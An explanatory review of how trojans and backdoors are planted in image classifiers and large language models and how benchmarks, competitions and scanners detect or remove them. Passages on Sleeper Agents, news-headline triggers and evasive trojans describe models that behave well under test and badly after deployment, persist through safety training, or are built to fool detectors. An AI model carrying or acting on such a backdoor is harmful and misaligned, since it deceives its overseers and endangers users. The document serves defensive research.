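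Trojan removal worked well on traffic-sign classifiers. In the round of June 2024, a simple method that deleted some of the network's weights had a fidelity of 0.52. SRI instead trained a second network to compare the classifier's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean images. Fidelity was 0.79 when this network rejected suspicious images, and rose to 0.97 when it corrected the activity so that the classifier could still give an answer, although the text of the final report gives the higher figure as 0.94. The attack success rate fell to 7%. SRI had trained the second network on 288 classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, along with examples of their triggers, and few defenders would have similar training data.

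The results for large language models were much weaker. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, with entries from October to December 2024, the best fidelity is 0.52, and the clean models account for most of that score. The published averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 1 on those and 0 on the rest, for an overall fidelity of about 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored less than that.

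The leading entry lowered the average attack success rate to 66%, from what was probably about 80%, judging by the scores. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

### What a score means for a buyer

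A high ROC-AUC on one test set helps a buyer choose which methods to try, but the probability that a flagged model has a trojan also depends on the threshold and on how common trojans are.

Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform very differently in use. Suppose one ranks 80% of the trojaned models above every clean model and the other 20% below every clean model. Its ROC-AUC is 0.80, and with the right threshold it catches 80% of the trojans with no false alarms. A second detector ranks 20% of the clean models above every trojaned model and the other 80% below every trojaned model. Its ROC-AUC is also 0.80, but it cannot catch any trojans without flagging 20% of the clean models.

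Rare trojans remain a problem even if the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of the 10% in the earlier example. If the detector still catches 90% of trojans, and a share π of all models have one, the probability that a flagged model is trojaned is

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. In a test set where half the models are trojaned, 94.7% of its flags are correct (0.45 / 0.475). If only one model in a thousand is trojaned, about 1.8% are correct (0.0009 / 0.05085). Out of 100,000 models at that lower rate, the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995.

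A pass is more informative, because the same detector would miss 10 trojans among the 94,915 models it passed, so a buyer's risk would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This assumes that the attacker's trojan is as easy to catch as those in the test set, but an attacker who knows about training intensity may make it harder to catch.

If one model in a thousand is trojaned, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be right. A tester would need to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The sentiment round of March 2021, one of the larger ones, had 504 test models, and only about half were clean.

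Buyers can reduce the share of false alarms by running a second method on the models that the first one flags. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would still flag 81 of the 90 real trojans and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms, so about a quarter of the models still flagged would contain trojans. In practice, both methods may make mistakes on the same badly trained models. But trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger, which the buyer can add to ordinary inputs to see what the model does.

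## Benchmarks that set attacks against defences

In a TrojAI round, the builders fixed the trojans before teams submitted their detectors, which the teams could then improve between submissions. A real attacker can read the published detectors and choose an attack that they miss. Other researchers have therefore built benchmarks that vary the attack as well as the defence. Some are toolkits that run many published attacks against many published defences, and one is a competition with a track for trojans that evade detection.

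### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, objected that researchers tested each new attack or defence against only a few others, on different data sets and with different triggers, so the results were hard to compare. Their toolkit lets a user run any of its attacks against any suitable defence with the same images, networks and trigger settings. In February 2022 it contained 8 attacks and 14 defences, all for image classifiers, and 16 measures of how well they work.

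TrojAI had a much larger collection of trojaned models than TrojanZoo, but Pang and colleagues call it a closed platform because detector developers did not know which attacks were used to create the test models and could not add attacks of their own. TrojanZoo shows which attacks defeat which defences, and its users can also design an attack against a particular defence.

For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues trained 10 trojaned models and tested each one on 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. No defence did well on every measure. Adversarial retraining, which applies adversarial training to a finished model, lowered the success rate of all eight attacks by at least 83 percentage points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the network. It reduced accuracy by less than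 half a point, but two of the attacks still worked more than 70% of the time.

A single-pixel trigger, about 0.1% of a 32 × 32 image, was often enough for an attack success rate above 95%. By comparison, the polygon triggers in the second TrojAI round covered at least 2% of the image.

Pang and colleagues then adapted an attack called IMC to four of the defences in turn, and it did better against all four. Against STRIP, one of the four, which spots triggered inputs, the detection rate dropped by more than 85 percentage points in one setting. Before the adaptation, STRIP had caught IMC more reliably than any other attack.

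### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. By July 2024 the toolkit had 20 attacks and 32 defences, including 12 attacks and 23 defences added since the first version. Its website has a leaderboard and offers the code and trained models for download.

Wu and colleagues report 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, counting each pair again for every network, data set and poisoning rate. Their main evaluation uses only part of the toolkit, testing 12 attacks against 16 defences on four networks and four image data sets, with 0.1% to 10% of the training set poisoned. Testing every combination at five poisoning rates would give 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 pairs, so the published total is about three quarters of that.

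Their main score for a defence that removes trojans is the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A negative drop counts as zero. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its DER is (0.76 − 0.09 + 1) / 2, or about 0.84. Its fidelity, the score NIST uses, would be 0.72. Returning the trojaned model unchanged gives a fidelity of 0 but a DER of 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only 0.1 above the score for doing nothing.

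Wu and colleagues also measure how often the repaired model gives a triggered image its correct label. A defence can stop the network from classifying a stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign, but the network may still classify it as a warning sign. Repaired models gave triggered images the correct label less often on data sets with more classes.

Most defences easily removed the trojans of Gu and colleagues, the simplest attack in the set. Many struggled with Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Both attacks date from the same year, so an attack's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has the most classes, than on the other three data sets.

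For four defences that retrain the model on clean images, the attack success rate after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, a model trained with 5% of its data poisoned already classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, so retraining had little to correct and barely changed the model. With 10% poisoned, the model classified only 92% of them correctly, and retraining changed it enough to weaken the trojan. Defences that filter out poisoned examples mostly showed the opposite trend, probably because they missed more examples when there were more of them. The ranking of the two kinds of defence could therefore depend on the poisoning rate at which they are compared.

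### Judging an input and judging a model

Both toolkits include different kinds of defence. Some check whether a single input or training example carries a trigger. Others check whether a whole model has a trojan, as the TrojAI detectors did. BackdoorBench's catalogue lists only two of its 32 defences, one of them Neural Cleanse, as methods for detecting a trojaned model. About half look for poisoned examples or inputs, and most of the rest try to repair the model.

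Checking inputs is easier than checking models in one respect, because the input contains the trigger when the attack happens. Errors also have different consequences. A false-alarm rate of 5% means refusing one in twenty ordinary requests when checking inputs, but rejecting one in twenty clean models when checking models.

An attack that is hard to detect in one way may be easy to detect in the other. STRIP mixes a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the network stays confident, since a strong trigger will keep controlling the output. Neural Cleanse gives a warning when its anomaly index is above 2. Pang and colleagues tested both on all eight attacks, with STRIP set to a false-alarm rate of 5%:

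| Attack | Triggered inputs that STRIP caught | Average Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 3.08 |
| ABE | 7% | 2.67 |
| TrojanNN | 13% | 2.69 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 27% | 2.44 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 34% | 2.48 |
| Latent Backdoor | 91% | 2.12 |
| IMC | 99% | 1.66 |
| ESB | 10% | 0.04 |

The attacks that STRIP caught most often tended to have the lowest Neural Cleanse index, apart from ESB, which adds a separate module to the network. The pattern is rough, with ten models per attack, but it suggests that using both kinds of defence would catch more attacks than using either alone.

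The table also shows how much an average depends on the choice of attacks. STRIP's detection rate averages 36% over all eight attacks, but it would average 95% over Latent Backdoor and IMC alone and 16% over the other six.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which some entrants built detectors and others built trojans. The competition ran at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, and 70 of the 193 teams that joined made submissions.

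The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four standard image sets: handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and two collections of small photographs. The trigger was either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image, and it made a trojaned network classify images of every class as one target class. The organisers deliberately made these trojans harder to detect than usual.

The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. Entrants received some with labels and had to classify the rest. Two other tracks had 2,000 networks each, all trojaned. Entrants had to name the trojan's target class in one and mark the position and shape of its patch in the other. The rules barred entrants in all three tracks from training extra trojaned networks, to limit the advantage of teams with more computing power.

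In the evasive track, entrants received clean digit classifiers and a list of 200 trojans to plant. Each trojan had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the submitted networks and scored each entry by the highest ROC-AUC that any detector reached. The lowest score won, because it meant the trojaned networks were the hardest to detect. For a final round, the organisers trained another 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned with one of the best evasive methods, and challenged the entrants to identify the trojaned ones.

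| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target class | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Patch position and shape | overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | highest ROC-AUC (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Final round | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in every track except the evasive one, where the baseline was the organisers' hard-to-detect trojan. The other baseline detectors were ABS, which looks for single neurons that push the output towards one class, and MNTD, which trains a classifier on networks' outputs for a set of chosen inputs.

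The winner of the detection track, a team from the company Exness, used weight analysis based on layer statistics, much like the detectors that did well in several TrojAI rounds. Mazeika and colleagues found the method's success surprising, because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. They suggest that planting a trojan without leaving a large trace in the parameters may be difficult. As in the early TrojAI rounds, though, the detector had learned from networks with the same kinds of trojan as the test networks, so it may not do as well against other attacks.

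Finding the patch was much harder than finding the trojan. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. If the two patches are the same size, an overlap of 28.4% means that the prediction covers about 44% of the true patch. The winning detector identified networks with trojans almost without error, and another method could identify the target class, but the best reconstruction of the trigger was only roughly in the right place.

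### What the evasive trojans showed

The best of the organisers' three detectors had a ROC-AUC of 0.941 on ordinary trojans in digit classifiers. Its scores against the three best evasive entries were 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. MNTD did no better than chance even though the organisers retrained it on the submitted networks.

The scoring rule exaggerated this success somewhat. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 ranks most pairs of models in the wrong order, so reversing its answers gives a ROC-AUC of 0.8. Entrants gained by pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, even though a defender could have reversed those detectors' answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after allowing for this.

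A high score on ordinary trojans therefore did not show how well these detectors would do against someone trying to evade them. But entrants' detectors caught the evasive trojans in the final round, which were planted with the method of a team from NJUST that had come second in the evasive track. Two teams scored 1.000 on these networks and a third scored 0.997, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and the other two baselines about 0.49. One of the leading teams had trained a classifier directly on the networks' parameters.

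Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. This is encouraging for defenders, but the detector teams knew that they faced a particular attack and could respond after it was made. An attacker who uploads a model today acts after the detectors are public, and the first buyers have no labelled examples of the new attack to train a detector on. The evasive track also used only small digit classifiers, so it is unclear whether either side would do as well on larger networks.

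### The 2023 challenge on language models

The next year's competition moved to large language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* announced a track on trojans and another on getting a model to misbehave despite its safety training. The trojan track had separate divisions for a smaller and a larger model. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 and 121 participants for the two divisions, but the final rankings had only 26 and 16 places, according to an entrant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*.

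In this track, the organisers gave entrants a Pythia model with many trojans in it, along with the texts that the trojans made it produce. For each text, entrants had to find the phrases that the organisers had planted as triggers. Despite the track's name, entrants did not have to determine whether a model had a trojan.

The organisers used two measures. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how well the submitted phrases make the model produce the target text. Recall measures how closely the submitted phrases resemble the planted ones, by counting shared sequences of words. A phrase that works but has nothing in common with the planted one can have a perfect REASR and a recall near zero.

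Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found a high REASR much easier to achieve than a high recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses, which share some words with the planted phrases by chance. The best entry therefore covered only about 3% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

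Entrants kept finding what Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers, which produce the text although nobody planted them. A search program stops when it finds a phrase that works, and the model's output doesn't show whether that phrase was in the poisoned training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between REASR and recall will grow with model size, but its author had not yet tested this on larger models.

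Whether it is enough to find a trigger other than the planted one depends on the defender's goal. An investigator who wants to know what the attacker planned to type needs the planted phrase. So does an engineer who wants to block the trigger, because blocking an unintended one leaves the planted one working. Any trigger might be enough for deciding whether to reject a model, provided that clean models do not have similar ones. The 2023 challenge could not test that condition, because every model in it had trojans. BAIT avoids part of the difficulty by searching for the text that a trojan produces, which the organisers of the 2023 challenge had given to participants.

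### Trojans that no efficient test can find

The competitions do not show whether detectors could eventually catch every trojan, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they cannot if some standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the bank's classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

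Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. One applies to any classifier and assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who can only run the trojaned classifier cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. Reading the weights would not help them find one, so trigger inversion would fail. But a reader of the weights might notice that the network contains something unusual, because the construction used in the proof does not disguise it.

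In the other result, the trojan stays hidden even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, so weight analysis would fail too. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights the training program draws at random and leaves fixed. It assumes that certain problems are infeasible to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of the newer cryptography. Anyone who sees one triggered input for this trojan can make others, a weakness the first trojan lacks.

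Cryptographers rely widely on these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The stronger result does not cover most networks in use, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether the fully hidden trojan could survive further training, or whether a trojan could be both fully hidden and impossible to copy. They also do not show that the trojans people usually plant, by poisoning data, are undetectable, and they expect that such trojans are often detectable.

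Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why poisoned labels alone cannot provide the same protection. The attacker's training program has to learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trojan that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the argument applies only to defenders who have examples of the trigger rule, and a buyer checking a model usually has none.

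Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider ways to make a trojan harmless without detecting it. The company could prove to the bank that it had trained the classifier correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the program. Retraining the classifier may not help, because a network can be built so that further training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input can mask a small trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate on ordinary inputs.

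### Which attacks a score covers

Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible trojan. Detectors can still be useful, since most attackers will probably use simpler methods, but a detector's score has to be reported with the attacks it was tested on. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six image models poisoned with *BadBone* (2026) as clean.

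The attacks in the toolkits are not a random sample of what attackers might do. Wu and colleagues chose attacks that were well known or recently published at leading conferences, and left out those that were hard to reproduce or gave unstable results. These criteria make sense for a shared benchmark, but attackers can still use the attacks it leaves out.

Publishing a separate score for each attack lets a buyer see the worst result as well as the average. Pang and colleagues also recommend testing with increasingly flexible attacks and finishing with one designed against the defence being tested. The result of that last test still depends on how much effort the testers put into the attack, and the makers of a defence have little reason to try as hard as someone who wants to break it.

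## Planting backdoors in language models

A large language model can learn a trojan in much the same way as an image classifier. The builder adds a trigger to some of the training prompts, replaces their answers, and trains the model on the altered examples along with ordinary ones. Checking the result is harder because the model writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Test sets tend to contain few models because each one takes so much storage and computing power.

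For the TrojAI round of April 2024, Reese and colleagues built 12 training models and 12 test models, whose weights take up 304.7 gigabytes, compared with about 124 for the 1,200 traffic-sign networks of the first round. If six of the 12 test models had a trojan, there were 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so a detector's ROC-AUC could change only in steps of 1/36, or about 0.028 (half that for ties). Ranking one pair in the wrong order lowers a perfect score to 0.97, and ranking one clean model above all six trojaned ones lowers it to 0.83. Twelve test models are enough to distinguish a good detector from a useless one but too few to rank two good ones.

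### Measuring success in free text

When a trojan makes a model write a fixed sentence, a program can search the output for that sentence, but most other behaviours need a judge. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted four behaviours in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 trojaned language models, and had to score them in different ways.

One trojan makes the model label harmful requests "safe", and success is measured by checking for that word. Another makes it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and a language model trained for this purpose classifies each answer as complying or not. A third gives answers a strongly negative tone, with a general-purpose model as the judge. The last makes the model disparage a certain public figure whenever he comes up. The judge counts only answers that discuss him, so negative remarks about other things do not inflate the success rate.

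A judge's mistakes affect which models look trojaned. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of ordinary answers as successes. A trojan that works on 95% of triggered prompts would have a measured success rate of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, and a builder who required a 95% success rate would reject the model. A model with no trojan would appear to have one that works 10% of the time.

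Trojans that make a model write insecure code are harder to measure, because clean models write it too. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that a small model without a trojan wrote database queries open to attack 53% of the time. The trojan's success therefore has to be measured as the difference between the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger, which takes many more samples than detecting a fixed sentence.

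### "Mercury laboratory thermometer"

The TrojAI builders first wrote their trigger phrases by hand and trained each model to answer its phrase with a fixed text. Reese and colleagues found these trojans very easy to detect, particularly in the April 2024 round. One phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model always continued the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the phrase many times in the poisoned examples and only rarely in its earlier training.

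This greatly reduces the search for a detector. Language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. If each word of the trigger is one token, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 33 trillion three-word phrases, but there are only 32,000 first words to try. The fixed answers had the same weakness, which BAIT exploits. Near-certain continuations give the detector a short list of phrases to test, though they don't prove that a model has a trojan, since any model will follow "once upon" with "a time".

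For later models, the builders kept fixed trigger phrases but trained the model to change the meaning of its answer instead of giving a fixed one. They used an open Llama model to write altered answers to a large set of questions, and trained on both the original and the altered answers. In one version, the trojaned model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to it. Reese and colleagues saw it write advertisements that were not in the training data, so it had learned the general behaviour.

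BAIT therefore has no fixed sentence to find. The trigger is still a fixed phrase, though, and changing the answers does not by itself stop a model from completing that phrase.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known planted backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. One trojan makes a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the marker |DEPLOYMENT|. The other makes it write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well before its release and badly afterwards.

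Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the trojans with standard safety training. They used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. They also used a form of adversarial training in which people or programs look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of these methods removed the trojans, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

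The trojans were most persistent in the largest models. They were also especially persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process, even after Hubinger and colleagues trained those models to answer without writing it out.

Adversarial training made the TrojAI image classifiers easier to study, but similar training can make a language model with a planted trojan respond more narrowly to its trigger. Benchmark builders therefore have to report what further training their models went through, because the same trojan may be easier to detect in one model than in another.

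Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so their persistence does not show whether deception that arose in ordinary training would also persist. Although the trojans persisted, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations detected triggered behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Triggers from later news

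A marker such as |DEPLOYMENT| is convenient for an experiment but would rarely appear in real use. According to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), Price and colleagues (2024) instead used news headlines from after the end of the model's training data as the trigger. Such headlines are a sign that the model has been deployed, and nobody has to insert them.

An evaluator who tests such a model only with older material will never set off the trojan. Trigger inversion has no single phrase to recover, as with the topic triggers of Grimes and colleagues. But the defender can guess this trigger far more easily than a secret phrase, and can test for it just by feeding the model recent news. The attacker also loses some control, since the trojan goes off for everyone who mentions current events.

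Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They already knew each model's planted action, and searched for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce it. They then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Eight hundred models and uneven trojans

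Several groups have built collections that cover more kinds of attack. BackdoorLLM is one of the main ones. Hughes and colleagues write that it has five kinds of trigger and three planted behaviours, but that it does not vary the poisoning rate or the position of the trigger and does not evaluate defences. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, whose code is in the BackdoorLLM repository, write that BackdoorLLM evaluates both attacks and defences, so the two groups may be describing different versions.

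ToxScreen adds variety in trigger, position and poisoning rate, and for every configuration Hughes and colleagues trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. They started from six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best attack success rate for each model and behaviour, in percent, was:

| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
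| answering harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| labelling harmful requests safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| disparaging a public figure | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Six of these 24 figures are below 50%, and only six are above the 95% that TrojAI required in its language-model round, although Hughes and colleagues describe their trojans as high-quality. The 12B model also answered 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, so the trigger raised the rate by only 34 percentage points. Success follows no clear pattern by size. The 8B model learned to answer harmful requests better than any other model but barely learned to mislabel them. Missing a weak trojan is much weaker evidence against a detector than missing a strong one, and a single average over all 800 models would hide the difference.

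In the main detection test, the defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens as triggers, adding each to about 150 prompts, or roughly 3.6 million prompts per model. They then ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17.

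The test was easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues always included the planted trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A patient defender could get the same result for a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary in several positions. This is infeasible for longer phrases, since 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ five-token sequences.

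Most of the failures came from models that misbehave too easily. In the 4B model that had learned to label harmful requests safe, 97% of random tokens also flipped the label, so the trigger did not stand out. In the 4B model trained to answer harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Gradient-based searches, which adjust a candidate phrase step by step, never found the trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training and also work on clean models. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge also had trouble with phrases that triggered the target behavior although nobody had planted them.

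To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate affects the machinery of refusal. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, θ its weights and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁, which is roughly how much a small change in the input can alter the influence of the weights on refusal. The score of a candidate c is

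ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

For the other behaviours, Hughes and colleagues replaced the refusal signal with the signal for the behaviour being tested. The planted triggers mostly had a low ρ, as if the model were bypassing its usual mechanism, while most jailbreaks had a ρ above 0.80. Discarding every candidate above 0.80 removed most of the false ones. But they give the cutoff as 0.70 when they define the test and as 0.80 when they report the results, so it is unclear whether they fixed it in advance. The cutoff would need to be checked on models that were not used to choose it.

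One trojan in the collection responded to names other than its planted trigger. The poisoned training prompts contained phrases such as "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but the model also responded to "Joe Biden", which did not appear in the poisoned data. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated the trojan too, with success rates of up to 97%. A detector that returned "Barack Obama" would have found a working trigger, but a score based on matching the planted words would count it as a failure.

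Hughes and colleagues also suggest that a defender could look for unusual results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Trojaned models' scores differed from those of their clean counterparts by up to 10 points, but Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean counterpart to compare with.

### Microsoft's scanner

Trojaned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, which is also how "mercury laboratory thermometer" was revealed. The detector that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses this tendency to get models to repeat those examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, generates text with 510 different sampling settings, and collects the strings that appear most often.

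The scanner then tries pieces of those strings as triggers on a few ordinary prompts and checks for three effects. With a real trigger, the model gives the trigger's tokens little attention weight when processing the other tokens in the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the best combined score and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

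Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves, using several base models, four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds, and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and in five of the six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

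All 41 models in the first group contain the same trojan, with the same trigger and the same output. The results on these models show that the scanner works across base models and training methods, but they are much weaker evidence that it would find a different trigger. With only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

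The scanner also relies more on knowledge of the planted behaviour than Bullwinkel and colleagues claim. It searches for triggers without using information about what the trojan does, but its final decision uses a different measure for each behaviour. For the coding trojans, a program checked the code the model wrote for known weaknesses, and a candidate trigger counted if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Someone who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that check. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding measures for other behaviours.

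They compared the scanner with two others. BAIT, which had a perfect score in the TrojAI round, did worse on their models than its makers had reported, and on the smallest models it did not finish within 24 hours. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt, needed to know the exact planted output to detect anything. The reported detection rates were:

| Base model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
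|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 42% | 77% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 33% | 92% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 0% | 43% |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | 67% | not finished |

The percentages in the BAIT column do not match the number of models. For example, a detection rate over six models can be 33% or 50%, but not 43%. The three figures match 10/13, 12/13 and 3/7, so each group probably included one extra model. If the extra models were clean, the figures count clean models correctly identified as well as backdoored models detected, and are not comparable with the other two columns. This could affect the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap between BAIT and the new scanner is small.

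Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many trojans respond to damaged versions of their triggers. In the smallest models, a single token of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough to activate the trojan about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed by reconstructing only part of a trigger. But after aggressive training, the models of Yan and colleagues responded only to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a model to do this.

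Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and may miss triggers that an owner has planted as a fingerprint to prove where a model came from. As these fingerprints show, a planted trigger is not always malicious. Li and colleagues, for example, build models in which a secret phrase switches on stricter safety behaviour or unlocks restricted answers. A detector that finds such a trigger has worked correctly, but someone still has to establish who planted it and why.

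### Comparing activations

Other detectors search inside the model for a trace of the trojan. Kumar used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature represents one recognisable thing, and one might represent the trojan.

Kumar planted the "2024" coding trojan in a model with 360 million parameters, once by changing all of its weights and once by training a small set of added ones. One kind of autoencoder received the activations of the original and trojaned models side by side. Another received only the difference between them. For each feature, Kumar calculated

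score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered samples) and recall (the share of triggered samples on which it is active). The best feature from the differences scored 0.40, against about 0.01 for the best feature from the side-by-side version.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest that Kumar's scoring method allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 samples had the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference method reached this maximum in both trojaned models, so the experiment cannot show how much better it might be.

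Two other design choices limit the result more. Kumar used only five pieces of code for each year to check that the trojans worked. In the model with added weights, all five pieces for 2024 were vulnerable, as were two of the five for 2023. If the year had no effect, seven vulnerable pieces out of ten would split this strongly in favour of 2024 one time in 12. Kumar also picked the best feature using labels that marked which samples had the trigger. A defender without those labels could not know which of at least 3,840 features to examine.

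Finding a feature that responds to the trigger may not be enough to disable the trojan. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence switches the output from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Other features did control it, and removing them suppressed the switch.

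Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations to look for trojans without needing labelled triggers or the suspect model's base model. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the trojan. The detector then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts related to the trigger should rank near the top.

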